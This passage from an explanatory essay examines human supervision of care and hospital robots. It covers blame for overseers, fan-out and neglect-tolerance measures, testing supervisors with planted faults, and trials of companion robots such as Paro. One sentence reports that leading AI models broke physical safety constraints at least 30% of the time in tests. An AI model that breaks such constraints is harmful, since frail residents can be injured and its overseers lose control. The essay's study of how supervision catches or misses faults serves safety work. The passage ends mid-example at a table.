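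One of Elish's cases is the 1979 accident at the Three Mile Island nuclear plant. A light in the control room showed that the system had signaled a valve to close. The operators took it to mean that the valve had closed, but the valve was stuck open. They received much of the blame, although their mistake was easy to make because the panel did not directly show the valve's position.

Suppose a robot in a care home walks residents to lunch at a pace only its manufacturer can change. The home has named a care worker as the robot's overseer. She may press the stop button, and she has told the manufacturer twice that the robot is too fast for a man who has started a new medicine. While she is helping someone else, the man stumbles trying to keep up and falls. Whoever fills in the incident form must explain why the overseer did not stop the robot.

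She fits Elish's description well because she is the nearest person with a title and had no control over the setting that caused the fall. But the concept applies only to misplaced blame, so it doesn't excuse everything an overseer does. If she had been walking beside the man and ignored his request to stop, she would deserve some of the blame.

If she was free to take the robot out of service after her second complaint, she shares responsibility for leaving it in use. If the manager had told her to keep it running because lunch was always late without it, the manager is largely responsible.

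### Tracking and tracing

A related idea, "meaningful human control", comes from the debate about autonomous weapons. Liu and Xu (2025), in *Human-controllable AI*, trace the term to a 2013 report by the campaign group Article 36 and note that it still has no universally accepted definition. The philosophers Filippo Santoni de Sio and Jeroen van den Hoven defined it more precisely in *Meaningful Human Control over Autonomous Systems* (2018).

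Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven adapted the two requirements of John Martin Fischer and Mark Ravizza's theory of moral responsibility into conditions for a whole system of people and machines. As Liu and Xu explain, the theory holds that people are responsible for an action if the process that produced it responds to reasons and is their own. Somebody who acts under hypnosis fails the second requirement.

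The "tracking" condition requires the system to respond to the relevant moral reasons of the people who design and use it, and to the relevant facts of its surroundings. The "tracing" condition requires at least one person involved in designing or using the system to understand, or be in a position to understand, what it can do and what effects it may have. That person must also be in a position to understand that others may rightly hold them responsible.

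The lunch robot fails the tracking condition. The man's unsteadiness is a fact about its surroundings, and his safety is a strong reason to slow down, but the robot's pace depends only on a factory setting. Closer watching by the care worker would help only a little, because she can only stop the robot, not slow it. If the robot slowed down whenever the man did, it could meet the condition on this point even with nobody watching. Tracking is therefore different from supervision, and a robot can have more of one and less of the other.

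The care worker doesn't meet the tracing condition. She knows that people will hold her responsible, but nobody has explained to her how the robot sets its pace. An engineer at the manufacturer does know how. The engineer has never met the man but doesn't need to have, since anyone who designs a walking robot for care homes can foresee that some residents will become slower. If the engineer can also see that others may rightly hold the design team responsible, the condition is met and responsibility traces to the manufacturer. If nobody involved in designing or using the robot has that understanding, naming the care worker as overseer won't meet the condition, because the title doesn't teach her how the robot works.

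One objection is that tracing is too easy to satisfy, since a company can nearly always point to an engineer who was "in a position to understand". Another is that tracking depends on which reasons are relevant. The kitchen staff have a reason to want everyone at the table by noon, and a robot that hurries people along responds to that reason very well. Someone still has to decide that an unsteady man's safety comes first, and neither condition determines who makes that decision.

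Even so, they show what the home should change. It could ask for control over the walking pace, within limits the manufacturer considers safe. It could train the care worker and confirm in writing that she may withdraw the robot without asking anyone. Its contract could require the manufacturer to answer safety complaints within a few days. These changes would give her some of the control her title implies.

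### ARC: permission that depends on touch

*ARC* (Autonomous Robotics Compliance), a September 2026 proposal from Wybe Labs, would limit a robot's autonomy before anyone names an overseer. In it, Eide and Holt (2026) argue that a robot's ability to do a task does not by itself give it permission to do so. Wybe Labs is a company based in Norway and the United States, and its proposal has no legal force.

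ARC has three layers. The first tests whether the AI model stays within physical safety limits. In the second, independent assessors examine the complete robot. In the third, the site's operator and a named responsible person decide whether to authorise one particular robot to do one kind of task at that site. A robot authorised to carry meals in one care home would need new permission to help residents stand up, or to carry meals at another site.

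To illustrate the difference between ability and permission, Eide and Holt imagine a resident who tells a robot, "Give me my insulin". The robot may be able to fetch it, but it should decline, call the nursing staff and record the request, without upsetting the resident.

A robot's highest permitted autonomy depends partly on how close its contact with people is. ARC's scale runs from A0, remote control, to A5, full autonomy without supervision, which no robot can currently qualify for. Physical assistance is limited to A2, at which the robot does the task under live supervision. Clinical actions are limited to A1, with the robot as an instrument of healthcare staff who supervise it continuously. Robots that only approach residents and interact with them can qualify for higher levels.

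The paper's example is a meal robot that starts at A2. To reach A3, it must complete at least 400 supervised hours, and its own behaviour must make intervention necessary no more than 0.25 times per 100 hours. It must also follow the prescribed safe response in at least 98% of the cases where something goes wrong, and have no unresolved serious incidents.

Eide and Holt acknowledge that these numbers are proposals without empirical validation. The intervention limit in particular is hard to verify in 400 hours, when it allows only one intervention. If interventions happen independently at a constant rate, a robot that needs 0.75 per 100 hours, three times the limit, would average three in 400 hours. But about 20% of the time it would have one or none and would pass. To show with 95% confidence that a robot meets the limit, a home would need about 1,200 hours without an intervention.

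ARC's automatic penalties are a better feature. A near miss suspends the robot's permission, any harm to a vulnerable person revokes it, and performance below the required standard lowers it by a level. In the lunch robot example, this would protect the care worker from having to choose between the robot and her manager. However, almost every care home resident is vulnerable, so even a bruise could end a robot's permission, and staff who value the robot might then hesitate to report the bruise.

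### Are the caps justified?

Eide and Holt justify the caps on contact by arguing that physical assistance depends on context that a robot can't reliably grasp without a human. They base this on one publication, by Saplacan and Tørresen, which their reference list describes as a study of older people's perceptions. Such a study is weak evidence about what robots can do, though it can show what people want or fear from them.

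They also cite tests in which leading AI models, such as GPT-5 and Claude Opus 4.1, broke physical safety constraints at least 30% of the time. These models date from 2025, and companies have since released much stronger ones, so the figure may no longer hold. It was still a good reason to test a robot's model before letting it near residents.

A better argument for live supervision is that a fall can do permanent damage within a second, and a frail person may not be able to get out of the way. A person in the room may still be too slow to stop a robot arm that moves suddenly, but they can see before the lift that a resident is in pain, steady someone who begins to sway, and get help afterwards. These are much stronger reasons to have somebody nearby than to have a supervisor at a distant screen.

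Touch is also an imperfect measure of risk. The woman who eats lunch with a robot arm receives physical assistance, so ARC would require live supervision. She can keep eating alone if she counts as the supervisor, but not if the supervisor has to be a member of staff. If ARC applied to automated insulin pumps, a pump would exceed the cap on clinical actions every night. The caps on contact would not apply to a companion robot that asks a widow about her dead husband, because it never touches her.

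### What live supervision would cost a care home

Eide and Holt give no cost figures, but the staff time can be roughly estimated. If supervising the meal robot takes one person's full attention, 400 hours is ten 40-hour weeks of work. A home that runs the robot four hours a day would need 100 days. A second robot would need its own permission, and possibly another 400 hours. This is a substantial expense for a small home, though temporary if the robot passes.

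Physical assistance will always need this supervision, because no amount of good performance raises the cap. If a robot helps each of ten residents out of bed or a chair three times a day, and each occasion takes ten minutes, somebody has to supervise for five hours a day. That adds up to about 1,800 hours a year, roughly a full-time job.

Whether the robot saves working time then depends on how many care workers the home now needs to move a resident. If it needs two, the robot can replace one of them and free five hours a day, but if it needs only one, the robot frees nobody.

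## What to measure when one person supervises robots doing physical tasks

Live supervision costs a care home much less if one person can look after several robots at once. Whether that works depends on how much attention the robots need and whether the person notices when one is in trouble. Someone who doesn't notice isn't really supervising, even with only one robot. Engineers have reasonable ways to estimate how much attention robots need, but it is harder to measure whether a person will notice trouble.

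### From neglect to fan-out

If the hospital dispatcher leaves a supply robot alone, it works well until a closed door or a badly parked trolley stops it. In *Metrics for Evaluating Human-Robot Interactions*, Olsen and Goodrich (2003) describe this with a curve of the robot's effectiveness against the time since somebody last paid attention to it, and they set a minimum acceptable level. The robot's neglect tolerance (NT) is the time it takes to fall below that level. Its interaction time (IT) is the time a person then needs to get it working acceptably again, including the time to work out what is wrong.

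Suppose that a supply robot has an NT of nine minutes and an IT of one minute. It goes through a ten-minute cycle and occupies the dispatcher for one of those minutes, which is a fraction IT / (NT + IT) = 0.1 of the dispatcher's time. Ten such robots would take up all of it. The number of robots one person can supervise, called the fan-out, is therefore one divided by that fraction:

fan-out = (NT + IT) / IT = NT / IT + 1 = 9 / 1 + 1 = 10

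One robot can work alone while the dispatcher spends a minute on each of the other nine. The "+ 1" in the formula stands for that tenth robot.

The formula also gives sensible answers in extreme cases. A robot that someone has to steer continuously has an NT of almost zero, so its fan-out is one. At the other extreme, Olsen and Wood (2004), in *Fan-out*, describe a manufacturing robot that has a very high fan-out because it takes a day to set up and then runs for days or months. A robot that helps a resident to stand up may do the whole movement by itself, but nobody can safely leave it alone for even a few seconds. By this measure it is as demanding as a teleoperated robot, and a care home can't save money by having one person watch two of them at once.

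### Ten robots and no slack

A fan-out of ten leaves the dispatcher no free time, so it works only if the robots need help exactly a minute apart. If two stop at the same moment, one has to wait, and the dispatcher has no spare minute later to catch up.

A more realistic assumption is that the robots stop at random, on average nine minutes after they last had help, and that interactions vary in length but average one minute. Standard queueing theory then gives an average wait of two minutes each time a robot stops. About seven and a half of the ten robots are working at any one time, instead of nine. The dispatcher is busy 83% of the time, which is probably too much. *Predicting Controller Capacity in Supervisory Control of Multiple UAVs* (Cummings and Mitchell, 2008) cites several studies in which people performed significantly worse once they were busy more than 70% of the time. The dispatcher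 would stay below that limit with seven robots (64%) but not with eight (71%).

Cummings and Mitchell corrected the fan-out formula by adding the waiting time (WT) to the interaction time:

fan-out = NT / (IT + WT) + 1

With a wait of two minutes, the corrected fan-out is 9 / 3 + 1 = 4. This is too low for the supply robots, because they wait two minutes only when there are ten of them, and four robots would rarely have to queue. With about six robots, the average wait is roughly 45 seconds, and using that wait in the formula also gives a fan-out of about six.

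Even six is too many if the dispatcher is slow to notice that a robot has stopped. Cummings and Mitchell count this delay as waiting time too. If the dispatcher took two minutes on average to notice, the corrected fan-out would be less than four. If a hospital put this dispatcher in charge of ten robots, the dispatcher would have the authority to stop any of them but, for much of the day, could not do so in time.

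### The delay that nobody notices

In Cummings and Mitchell's experiment, simulated aircraft waited mostly because their supervisor had not noticed a problem. Twelve people, most with some military or flying experience, each supervised four aircraft attacking air defences. The aircraft flew themselves, but unexpected events forced the supervisor to change the plan seven times in one half-hour session and 13 times in the other.

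People took 82 seconds on average to deal with an aircraft's problem once they had turned to it. Aircraft waited an average of 35 seconds in the queue, and 264 seconds when the person hadn't realised they needed attention. Those unnoticed waits made up 63% of all waiting time in the easier session and 72% in the harder one.

Including all these waits reduced the predicted number of aircraft per person by between 36% and 67%, depending on how the computer helped. The reduction was 36% with the most automated version, in which the computer armed and fired the weapons itself unless the person vetoed this within 30 seconds. In another version, the computer pointed out busy periods ahead and suggested schedule changes. People became so absorbed in improving the schedule that they overlooked aircraft that needed help immediately.

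The exact percentages are uncertain, since only three people used each version. Cummings and Mitchell also inferred from mouse clicks whether the person had noticed a problem. If an aircraft needed attention and the person was doing nothing, they counted the time as unnoticed, though some of it may have been time spent thinking about what to do. But the unnoticed waits were more than seven times as long as the queues, so misclassifying some of the time would probably not change the main result.

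Other research supports giving supervisors fewer robots than the maximum. Donmez, Nehme and Cummings (2010) found in *Modeling Workload Impact* that vehicles waited longer for attention when operators were busier. Whetten, Goodrich and Guo studied teams of operators who shared a group of robots, and their simulations suggest that people may be more effective working below full capacity.

### Why neglect tolerance is hard to measure

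Engineers can overestimate a robot's neglect tolerance if they measure it without a supervisor. Olsen and Wood placed simulated robots at random, gave each a random goal and timed how long it made progress. The results were consistently higher than when people used the robots. Users who saw a robot heading into a dead end redirected it long before it got stuck. They also gave robots shorter tasks than necessary because they didn't trust them with longer ones.

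Olsen and Wood therefore switched to "activity time", the time from one command until the robot stops making progress or gets another command. This measure fits real use better, but it depends on the user as well as the robot. A nervous dispatcher who corrects a robot every three minutes will make it look less capable than a relaxed dispatcher would.

Interaction time depends partly on how many robots the person supervises. Olsen and Wood divide it into four parts: checking all the robots and choosing one, remembering what that robot was doing, working out a solution, and giving the command. Checking the robots and switching between them take longer when there are more of them. The dispatcher's one minute per robot might be realistic for three robots but too short for eight.

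A manufacturer can also raise neglect tolerance without improving the robot. Olsen and Goodrich point out that a slower robot takes longer to reach the next obstacle, so it can go longer without attention. The hospital would then need fewer dispatchers per robot but more robots to deliver the same number of dressings. The hospital should compare deliveries per hour of staff time instead of neglect tolerance.

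For care robots, though, the bigger problem is that neglect tolerance is an average. A robot that usually works for nine minutes before stopping harmlessly in a corridor may, once a year, keep moving when somebody has fallen in front of it. That event barely affects the average, but it is the main reason to have a supervisor. Neglect tolerance also depends on what someone chooses as the acceptable minimum performance. A manager who requires only that deliveries arrive on time will get a higher figure than one who also requires that nobody has had to jump out of the robot's way.

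*Teams*, part of the online edition of Goodrich and Schultz's survey, describes fan-out as an upper limit on how many identical, independent robots one person can manage, useful only as a guideline for designers. It also raises the more practical question of how many people are needed to manage a fixed number of robots if staff can hand robots over to one another. For example, a hospital with ten supply robots could have one dispatcher at night and two during the lunchtime rush.

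### How much help a Waymo car can get

Robotaxi companies share a fleet among a group of people. In February 2026, Waymo had about 70 remote assistants on duty for 3,000 cars. Seventy people can work a total of 70 × 60 = 4,200 minutes in an hour, so if the whole fleet is out, each car can get an average of at most 4,200 / 3,000 = 1.4 minutes of help an hour.

This is an upper limit that Waymo's cars would reach only if every assistant were busy all the time, and the cars may use far less. If the assistants were busy 70% of the time, each car would get about one minute an hour. The 70 assistants also include the specialists who deal with collisions and the emergency services, and a collision can take much longer than an ordinary question. Calculating the actual rate would require knowing how many requests the cars send and how long the assistants spend on each.

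The fan-out formula describes one person with their own group of robots, so it doesn't fit Waymo's arrangement, in which assistants share the cars. If two cars need help at the same moment, two assistants can respond, so queues are shorter than if each assistant had 43 cars of their own.

A car that doesn't detect a problem sends no request, so the assistants' response times would not include the delay that mattered most in Cummings and Mitchell's experiment.

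### Asking supervisors what they know

Researchers test situation awareness to find out whether a supervisor would notice trouble. The usual definition has three levels: perceiving what is there, understanding what it means and foreseeing what will happen next. In the best-known test, the Situation Awareness Global Assessment Technique (SAGAT), researchers freeze a simulation without warning, hide the displays and ask the person questions. They compare the answers with what was happening when the simulation stopped.

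A test for the hospital dispatcher might include these questions:

- Which robots are standing still? (perceiving)
- Why has the robot on the third floor stopped? (understanding)
- Which delivery will be late if you do nothing for the next five minutes? (foreseeing)

A dispatcher who can answer only the question about which robots are standing still has watched the screen without following the work.

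The questions have to match the job. Steinfeld, Fong and colleagues (2006), in *Common Metrics for Human-Robot Interaction*, consider a detailed analysis of the task the most important part of using SAGAT. They mention a study by Scholtz and colleagues, who examined when people had intervened in the driving of autonomous off-road vehicles, and based their questions on those interventions. Scholtz's 2003 paper on human roles is also a good starting point, because it lists what a supervisor needs to know:

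- the overall situation
- the mission or task plan
- what each robot is doing, including any deviation that may require intervention
- who else is interacting with the robots

The last item could be easy to overlook in a hospital, where a nurse may have told a robot to wait outside a ward. A dispatcher who doesn't know this may conclude that the robot is stuck and send it in.

Freezing the task to question the supervisor works well in a simulation but not on a real ward, where patients still need their dressings. The test can also make people more attentive than usual, because someone who expects questions about stationary robots will look for them while the researchers are present. And a person can know exactly what is wrong without being able to do anything about it, like a daughter who can only watch her mother's room through a camera.

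### Watching when nothing happens

Situation awareness tends to decline when a machine does the work and a person only watches. Researchers call the result the "out-of-the-loop performance problem". In the 1990s, they studied it in a navigation task automated with an expert system, a program that applies experts' rules to a problem. When the program failed, people with low situation awareness took longer to make decisions. How much awareness they lost depended largely on how much control they had kept, probably because people remember and understand information better if they have had to use it. In their later experiment, Endsley and Kaber similarly found that people recovered less well from a failure if they had not been carrying out the actions themselves.

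*Ironies of Automation* (Bainbridge, 1983), which is mainly about industrial plants, explains why this problem is so hard to avoid. Designers automate whatever they can and leave the operator with the rest, which is usually the difficult part. The operator then gets little practice, so their skills fade. But operators normally have to take over when something is wrong, and that requires more skill than routine operation.

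Knowledge of the current situation also takes time to build. Bainbridge notes that operators who controlled a plant by hand might arrive 15 to 30 minutes before their shift to get a feel for what it was doing. A dispatcher interrupted at paperwork by a robot's alarm gets no such preparation.

Bainbridge cites studies showing that even a highly motivated person can't keep effective visual attention on something for more than about half an hour if very little happens. An automatic alarm can do the monitoring, but then someone has to notice when the alarm fails. Making operators write down readings doesn't keep them attentive, because people can copy numbers without taking them in.

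This is a serious problem for any rule that requires someone to watch a very reliable robot. A meal robot that just meets the intervention limit in Eide and Holt's ARC proposal would give its supervisor only one problem to catch in 400 hours. Bainbridge's half-hour limit suggests that the supervisor may well miss it.

*The ironies of human factors* (2025) repeats Bainbridge's argument that unskilled people can't monitor automation because they don't know what they are looking at or looking for. Bainbridge concluded that the most successful automated systems, which rarely need anyone to step in, may need the most investment in training. One of her suggestions was to let operators control the process by hand for a short period in each shift. The dispatcher could maintain the skill by steering one robot through the basement with the joystick for a few minutes every morning.

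### A common set of measures

By 2006, researchers were using so many different measures that it was hard to compare their results. Steinfeld and colleagues proposed a common set for mobile robots. They sorted the measures that apply to most tasks into three groups, which describe the whole team of people and robots, the human operator, and the robot. They also listed measures for particular kinds of work, such as the number of unintended collisions between a robot's arm and its surroundings during manipulation.

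Several of these measures can help a hospital or care home judge supervision, but all of them leave something out.

| Measure | What it shows | What it can miss |
|---|---|---|
| Fan-out | About how many similar robots one person can keep working | Robots that fail without anyone noticing |
| Neglect tolerance | How long a robot works acceptably without attention | Rare, sudden failures |
| Ratio of operator time to robot time | How much attention an hour of the robot's work costs | Whether the attention came when the robot needed it |
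| Intervention rate | How often a person stepped in | Problems that nobody caught |
| Intervention response time | How fast a person dealt with a known problem | The time before anybody knew about it |
| Situation awareness | What the supervisor knew when asked | Whether the supervisor would act on it |
| Workload | How demanding the supervisor finds the job | Boredom, which can look like an easy job |

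Steinfeld and colleagues illustrate the ratio of operator time to robot time with a person who spends five minutes entering a route that the robot then follows for an hour, a ratio of 1:12. The ratio does not show whether the person looked at the robot during that hour, which matters a good deal in a corridor full of patients but hardly at all in an empty warehouse.

Response time can be divided into four parts: the time it takes for the robot's request to arrive, for the operator to notice it, to understand the situation and plan, and to act. Measuring each part helps to find the cause of a delay. A louder signal may help if the operator is slow to notice requests, while a better view of the robot's surroundings may be more useful if planning takes longest.

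If the clock starts when the robot first asks for help or when the operator first recognises the problem, the measurement leaves out the time in which the robot is doing something wrong and neither the robot nor any person has detected it. A supervisor is there partly to shorten that time, so it should be measured too. This is difficult because investigators usually learn when a problem began only if it leads to an accident or the robot's records happen to show it.

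Workload scores are also ambiguous. Researchers often measure workload with the NASA Task Load Index, a questionnaire in which people rate how demanding a task was. Ratings generally fall as robots become more autonomous. But Cummings and Mitchell note that people can lose situation awareness through boredom and complacency as well as overwork. A low score may therefore come from a supervisor who has everything under control or from one who has stopped paying attention.

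Steinfeld and colleagues point out that the less able a robot is to detect that it is in trouble, the more a person has to monitor it. Norton, Admoni and colleagues (2022) later proposed measures for robots that assess their own proficiency before, during or after a task. A hospital could use these measures to decide how far its dispatcher can rely on the robots' requests for help. If the robots report nine out of ten of their problems, the dispatcher still has to watch for the ones they miss.

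### A quiet month and how to check it

Suppose a hospital's dispatcher intervened only six times last month. The manager might conclude that the robots are very good. But the robots may have made many more mistakes that the dispatcher missed. If every intervention was necessary, the number of interventions is simply

interventions = faults × share of faults that the supervisor catches

The intervention rate alone doesn't show what share of faults a supervisor catches. Six interventions could mean that the supervisor caught all six faults that occurred, or only six of 60.

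This ambiguity also affects permission schemes such as ARC, because the same robot will qualify for more autonomy more easily under an inattentive supervisor than under a careful one. If the supervisor catches only half of the faults, a robot that needs 0.5 interventions per 100 hours will seem to need 0.25, which is just within ARC's limit. Other records, such as a nurse's near-miss reports, may reveal some of the missed faults, but only those that somebody saw.

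The hospital can distinguish between the two explanations by deliberately planting faults and counting how many the dispatcher notices. If it plants 20 during the month and the dispatcher catches 12, the catch rate is about 60%. If the dispatcher caught real faults at the same rate, the six interventions would correspond to about ten real faults, four of which went unnoticed.

Twenty planted faults give only a rough estimate of the dispatcher's true catch rate, which could plausibly be anywhere from 36% to 81%. The number of real faults could therefore be between about seven and 17, and chance in how many of them the dispatcher caught widens that range further. The estimate is still much more informative than the six interventions alone, because it makes both a perfect supervisor and a total of 60 faults unlikely.

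Planted faults also solve the problem with response times. The hospital knows exactly when each fault began, so it can measure the whole delay, including the time before anyone noticed the fault.

The planted faults have to resemble real ones. If they all trigger an alarm, they test only whether the dispatcher responds to alarms. To test whether the dispatcher notices a fault without an alarm, the hospital could make a robot's dot stand still on the floor plan while its status remains "on its way". It could use recorded or simulated data for a robot that is safely parked, so no patient has to wait for a delivery or share a corridor with a faulty machine. But this tests only how well the dispatcher watches the screen. Someone who supervises a robot from inside the room needs a different test, such as a rehearsal in which a colleague plays the resident.

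People have often suggested keeping operators alert by artificially giving them more events to notice. Bainbridge warns against doing this by making the computer fail more often, because the operators would stop trusting it. They might then check everything or do the work themselves. Their distrust would also spoil the other measurements, since Olsen and Goodrich expect people who distrust a robot to intervene much sooner, which shortens its measured neglect tolerance.

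A hospital can reduce this risk by planting few faults and telling the dispatcher about each one immediately afterwards. The dispatcher should know in advance that there will be tests, but not when. Without that warning, the first test may feel like a trap, and staff may become less willing to report their own mistakes. The hospital should also keep the planted faults out of the robots' records, so that nobody blames the robots for them.

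A poor result may reflect how the job is set up rather than a careless dispatcher. If the dispatcher catches nearly every problem in the first half-hour of a shift and very few afterwards, the hospital is probably asking them to watch closely for longer than people can. It should arrange shorter spells of watching or better alarms. If the dispatcher misses problems mainly at noon, when all the robots are out, they probably have too many robots to supervise.

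## What to measure when the robot's work is care or company

The less of a dispatcher's time a hospital's supply robots take, the better. But a companion robot has failed if nobody spends time with it, so a care home can't simply adopt the hospital's measures.

### Minutes, smiles and finished tasks

Fan-out and neglect tolerance are higher when a robot needs less human attention. For a companion robot, needing less attention is an advantage only when the attention is the supervisor's. The resident's time with the robot is the service itself, so reducing it doesn't make the robot more efficient. More time isn't always better, though. A resident may talk to a robot for two hours because she enjoys it, because nobody else has visited, or because she can't make it leave, and the robot's log would look much the same in each case.

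Counting interventions doesn't solve this, because a session can pass without any and still leave the person worse off. If the robot speaks politely and the resident answers, the supervisor sees no reason to step in, but the resident may have missed lunch with her friends or come to believe, wrongly, that the robot will fetch help if she falls.

A robot can also do harm by completing its task. Zhong and Schmiedel give the example of a robot that helps nursing home residents turn on the light. Residents may appreciate the convenience, but if they rely on the robot for many simple things, they may get less mental stimulation and gradually lose some autonomy. Some researchers cited by Leineweber and colleagues similarly suspect that a robot may only "satisfice" emotional needs, or meet them just well enough. A lonely man who stops complaining because he has a robot to talk to may still be lonely.

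Researchers have not agreed on what to measure instead. Wang and colleagues found a wide range of measures across 86 studies of robots with language models, which makes the results hard to compare. They also found a trend towards assessing people's experience as well as the robot's performance. That is an improvement, but a care home needs to know more than how someone feels during a session.

### Five measures and whom to ask

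The most important measure is whether people's health and wellbeing improve. Researchers can use existing scales for this. The trials in the meta-analysis *Effectiveness of Companion Robot Care for Dementia* used scales for quality of life, loneliness, depression and agitation, among other things. A care home should ask residents, or their carers when residents can't answer, and keep measuring long enough for the novelty of the robot to wear off.

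A home should also count refusals and what happens after each one. It first has to decide what honouring a refusal means. A robot that offers company should leave at once, while residents and staff might agree that a robot giving a therapy reminder may ask once more. The home should count a nurse's decision to come back about a vital drug separately, because a person made it. The robot's log isn't enough, because a robot that doesn't recognise a refusal won't record it. Somebody has to watch some of the visits or ask the residents.

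The home should then talk briefly with residents to find out whether they know what the robot is and who is watching them through it.

Time with human carers is easy to overlook because it can shrink without anyone deciding to cut it. Leineweber and colleagues report fears that robots will replace human contact, but also the argument that robots may provide company during a pandemic to people who would otherwise have none. To find out which is happening, a home can record how long carers spend with each resident, excluding tasks such as washing and dressing, before and after the robot arrives. Researchers can also compare a robot with human company directly. In *PARO ROBOT INTERACTION DECREASES PAIN AND AGITATION SCORES IN HOSPITALIZED OLDER ADULTS*, Cacchione, Munsterman and colleagues (2023) gave 45 hospital patients two one-hour sessions with the robot seal Paro, while a research assistant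 spent time with another 42.

Care workers are the best source on staff workload, since a manager's rota won't show who charged the robot or repeatedly explained it to a resident. The home should ask them how many hours they spend on the robot and how heavy the work feels, because a robot can make an afternoon calmer without saving any time.

### A short test for residents

Scholtz's bystander has to work out from experience what a robot will do. That suggests four questions for a resident, and a robot in a bedroom makes two more necessary:

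1. What is the robot doing now?
2. What can it do for you, and what can't it do?
3. What can you get it to do? Can you show me how you would make it leave?
4. What will it do if you don't answer it?
5. Is it a machine, or is a person speaking through it?
6. Who can see or hear you through it, and whom does it tell?

A wrong answer to the second question may be the most dangerous. A resident who thinks the robot will call for help after a fall may not reach for the alarm cord. The third question includes a demonstration because someone may know the right command but speak too quietly for the robot to hear it.

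Staff should take the test first, because residents can't be expected to know whether the manufacturer keeps recordings if the care workers don't.

The person asking should explain that the questions test the robot. In Scholtz and Bahrami's experiment, some students blamed themselves when they couldn't make sense of a robot dog, and a resident who feels examined may do the same. The home should treat a wrong answer as a reason to change the robot, for example by adding a larger stop button or a light that shows when the camera is on.

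Someone with dementia may give the right answers one day and forget them by the next, so staff should repeat the test on different days. If a resident can't remember that her daughter can watch her through the robot, the home shouldn't treat last month's explanation as permission to film her today.

### A robot seal and its switched-off twin

*Use of a Robotic Seal as a Therapeutic Tool* (Moyle, Jones and colleagues, 2017) reports what was then the largest trial of Paro, with 415 people with dementia in 28 Australian care facilities. The researchers randomly assigned each facility to one of three groups. In nine facilities, residents had Paro to themselves for 15 minutes, three afternoons a week, for ten weeks. In ten others, they had the same seal with its robotic features disabled. The remaining nine provided usual care. A research assistant handed over the seal, left the resident to do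 as they liked with it, and came back to collect it.

Trained coders then scored videos of the residents. After ten weeks, residents with the working Paro looked at it moderately more and talked to it slightly more than the others did with the disabled seal. But the working seal was no better than the disabled one for mood or agitation. Paro had produced clearly more pleasure than the disabled seal in the first week, but there was no significant difference by the fifth. Compared with usual care, residents with Paro showed slightly more pleasure and slightly less agitation after ten weeks.

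Care staff also rated how agitated each resident had been over the previous two weeks, and these ratings did not differ between the three groups. If the researchers had measured only engagement, Paro would have looked like a clear success. The video and the staff ratings could both be accurate, because someone can enjoy 15 minutes with Paro without being calmer for the rest of the week. The ratings may also have missed a real effect, since many care workers left the form incomplete or didn't return it.

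Anger rose in the Paro group in the first and fifth weeks compared with usual care. Moyle and colleagues reviewed the videos and found that the anger came from a few residents and was not directed at the seal. In some cases, Paro had interrupted what a resident was doing, other residents kept handling it, or somebody had taken it away. A supervisor in the room could have dealt with most of these problems, but a group average would hide them.

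Coders and care staff judged the results. Research assistants asked residents for verbal agreement before each session, which is a good safeguard, but no measure included the residents' own opinions of the seal. Residents in the Paro group attended an average of 25.8 of their 30 sessions. The paper doesn't separate refusals from other reasons for missing a session, although the number of refusals would have been the closest indication of those opinions.

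### A trial in which care workers felt the benefit

A more recent study, *A Randomized Trial Using PARO with Minimal Caregiver Involvement on Older Adults* (Inoue, Kono and colleagues, 2026), tested Paro with residents of six Japanese group homes for people with dementia in 2019 and 2020. Staff put Paro on a table in the common room for an hour, either once or three times a week for a month, and invited residents to play with it as a group. Staff were supposed to step in only if a resident needed help to reach Paro or kept it to themselves. The analysis included 53 residents in the once-weekly group and 32 in the three-times-weekly group.

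The chief care worker rated the severity of each resident's symptoms and the burden they placed on staff. The burden score, which ranges from 0 to 60, improved by 3.3 points more with three sessions than with one, with a 95% confidence interval from 0.3 to 6.3. Severity improved by 2.0 points more, but the interval included zero, so the trial doesn't show that residents' symptoms improved. Inoue and colleagues call the difference clinically meaningful and think a larger trial would have confirmed it. They had planned for 147 participants, but the pandemic ended recruitment early.

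Even the result for burden is uncertain. The two groups differed at the start, with an average burden of 9.5 in the once-weekly group and 5.8 in the other. The homes' staff also put Paro on the table, so the care workers who did the rating probably knew how often each group had it. Burden here means how troublesome the symptoms were for staff, so the result doesn't show whether Paro saved them any time.

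Families or guardians gave consent, and staff also asked residents whenever possible, but nobody asked the residents to judge the outcome. The researchers left out people who showed an aversion to Paro, so the results apply only to residents who could at least tolerate it.

### The autism therapy trials

*Efficacy and effectiveness of robot-assisted therapy for autism spectrum disorder* (David, Baxter and colleagues, 2025) reports two randomised trials from the DREAM project, in which a therapist could overrule each of the robot's proposals. The first trial took place in a clinic with 69 children, aged 4.4 on average. The second had 63 children, aged 5.9 on average, who had five sessions with a simpler set-up meant for schools or homes. In both trials, the children did as well with the robot as with standard therapy. In the clinic, they were also significantly more engaged.

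According to The Star's *Robots are teaching autistic children social skills and it's actually working* (2026), the researchers measured engagement by smiling and eye contact, and cautioned that no group had gone without therapy. Equal results could therefore mean that both treatments helped, or that children of this age improve anyway. Van Der Steen, Kamphorst and Griffioen (2025) could distinguish between these explanations in their trial of dog therapy for children with autism or Down syndrome, because they compared 24 children who had sessions with a real dog, 21 who had a robot dog and 20 who had neither. They asked parents to fill in questionnaires.

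In the DREAM clinic trial, clinicians were the main judges. trials.co's *The Efficacy of Robot-enhanced Therapy for Children With Autism Spectrum Disorders (DREAM-RCT)*, a copy of the trial's registry entry, lists clinicians' ratings of how well each child imitated, took turns and followed another person's attention. Parents filled in one questionnaire. None of the measures recorded the child's opinion, although Byford's *Robot-assisted therapy may help kids with autism* reports that the researchers had consulted children, parents and teachers about the design.

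Children this young can't fill in a questionnaire, but the researchers could have used a touchscreen to ask for their preferences. *The DREAM Dataset* (Billing, Belpaeme and colleagues, 2020) describes an exercise in which the child picked a favourite from five pictures on a touchscreen. The researchers could have shown the robot, the therapist and an empty chair on the same screen and asked the child whom to play with next.

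Billing and colleagues also report that in the robot sessions, one therapist sat beside the table and a second supervised the robot from behind the child. In the standard sessions, a person took the robot's place and a therapist again sat at the side. Both kinds of session needed two adults for one child, so the robot in the clinic saved no staff.

### Japanese nursing homes

Lee, Iizuka and Eggleston (2025) found that Japanese nursing homes with robots tended to have more staff, which is reassuring for anyone who fears that robots will replace care workers. But staffing figures don't include residents' opinions. A home could hire two more care workers and its residents could still spend less time with staff, if the new workers are busy answering the robots' alarms.

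### An invented care home

In this invented example, a care home's robots visit residents in the afternoon to chat and play music. At first, one care worker supervises three robots from a screen. The visits go well, so the manager has the same care worker supervise ten, still for 120 hours a month. Residents refuse one in ten visits, and the robots miss 30% of these refusals, usually because the resident turns away without speaking.

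| In one month | Three robots | Ten robots |
|---|---|---|
| Visits | 600 | 2,000 |
| Visits per hour of supervision | 5 | 17 |
| Interventions | 24 | 20 |
| Interventions per 100 visits | 4 | 1 |
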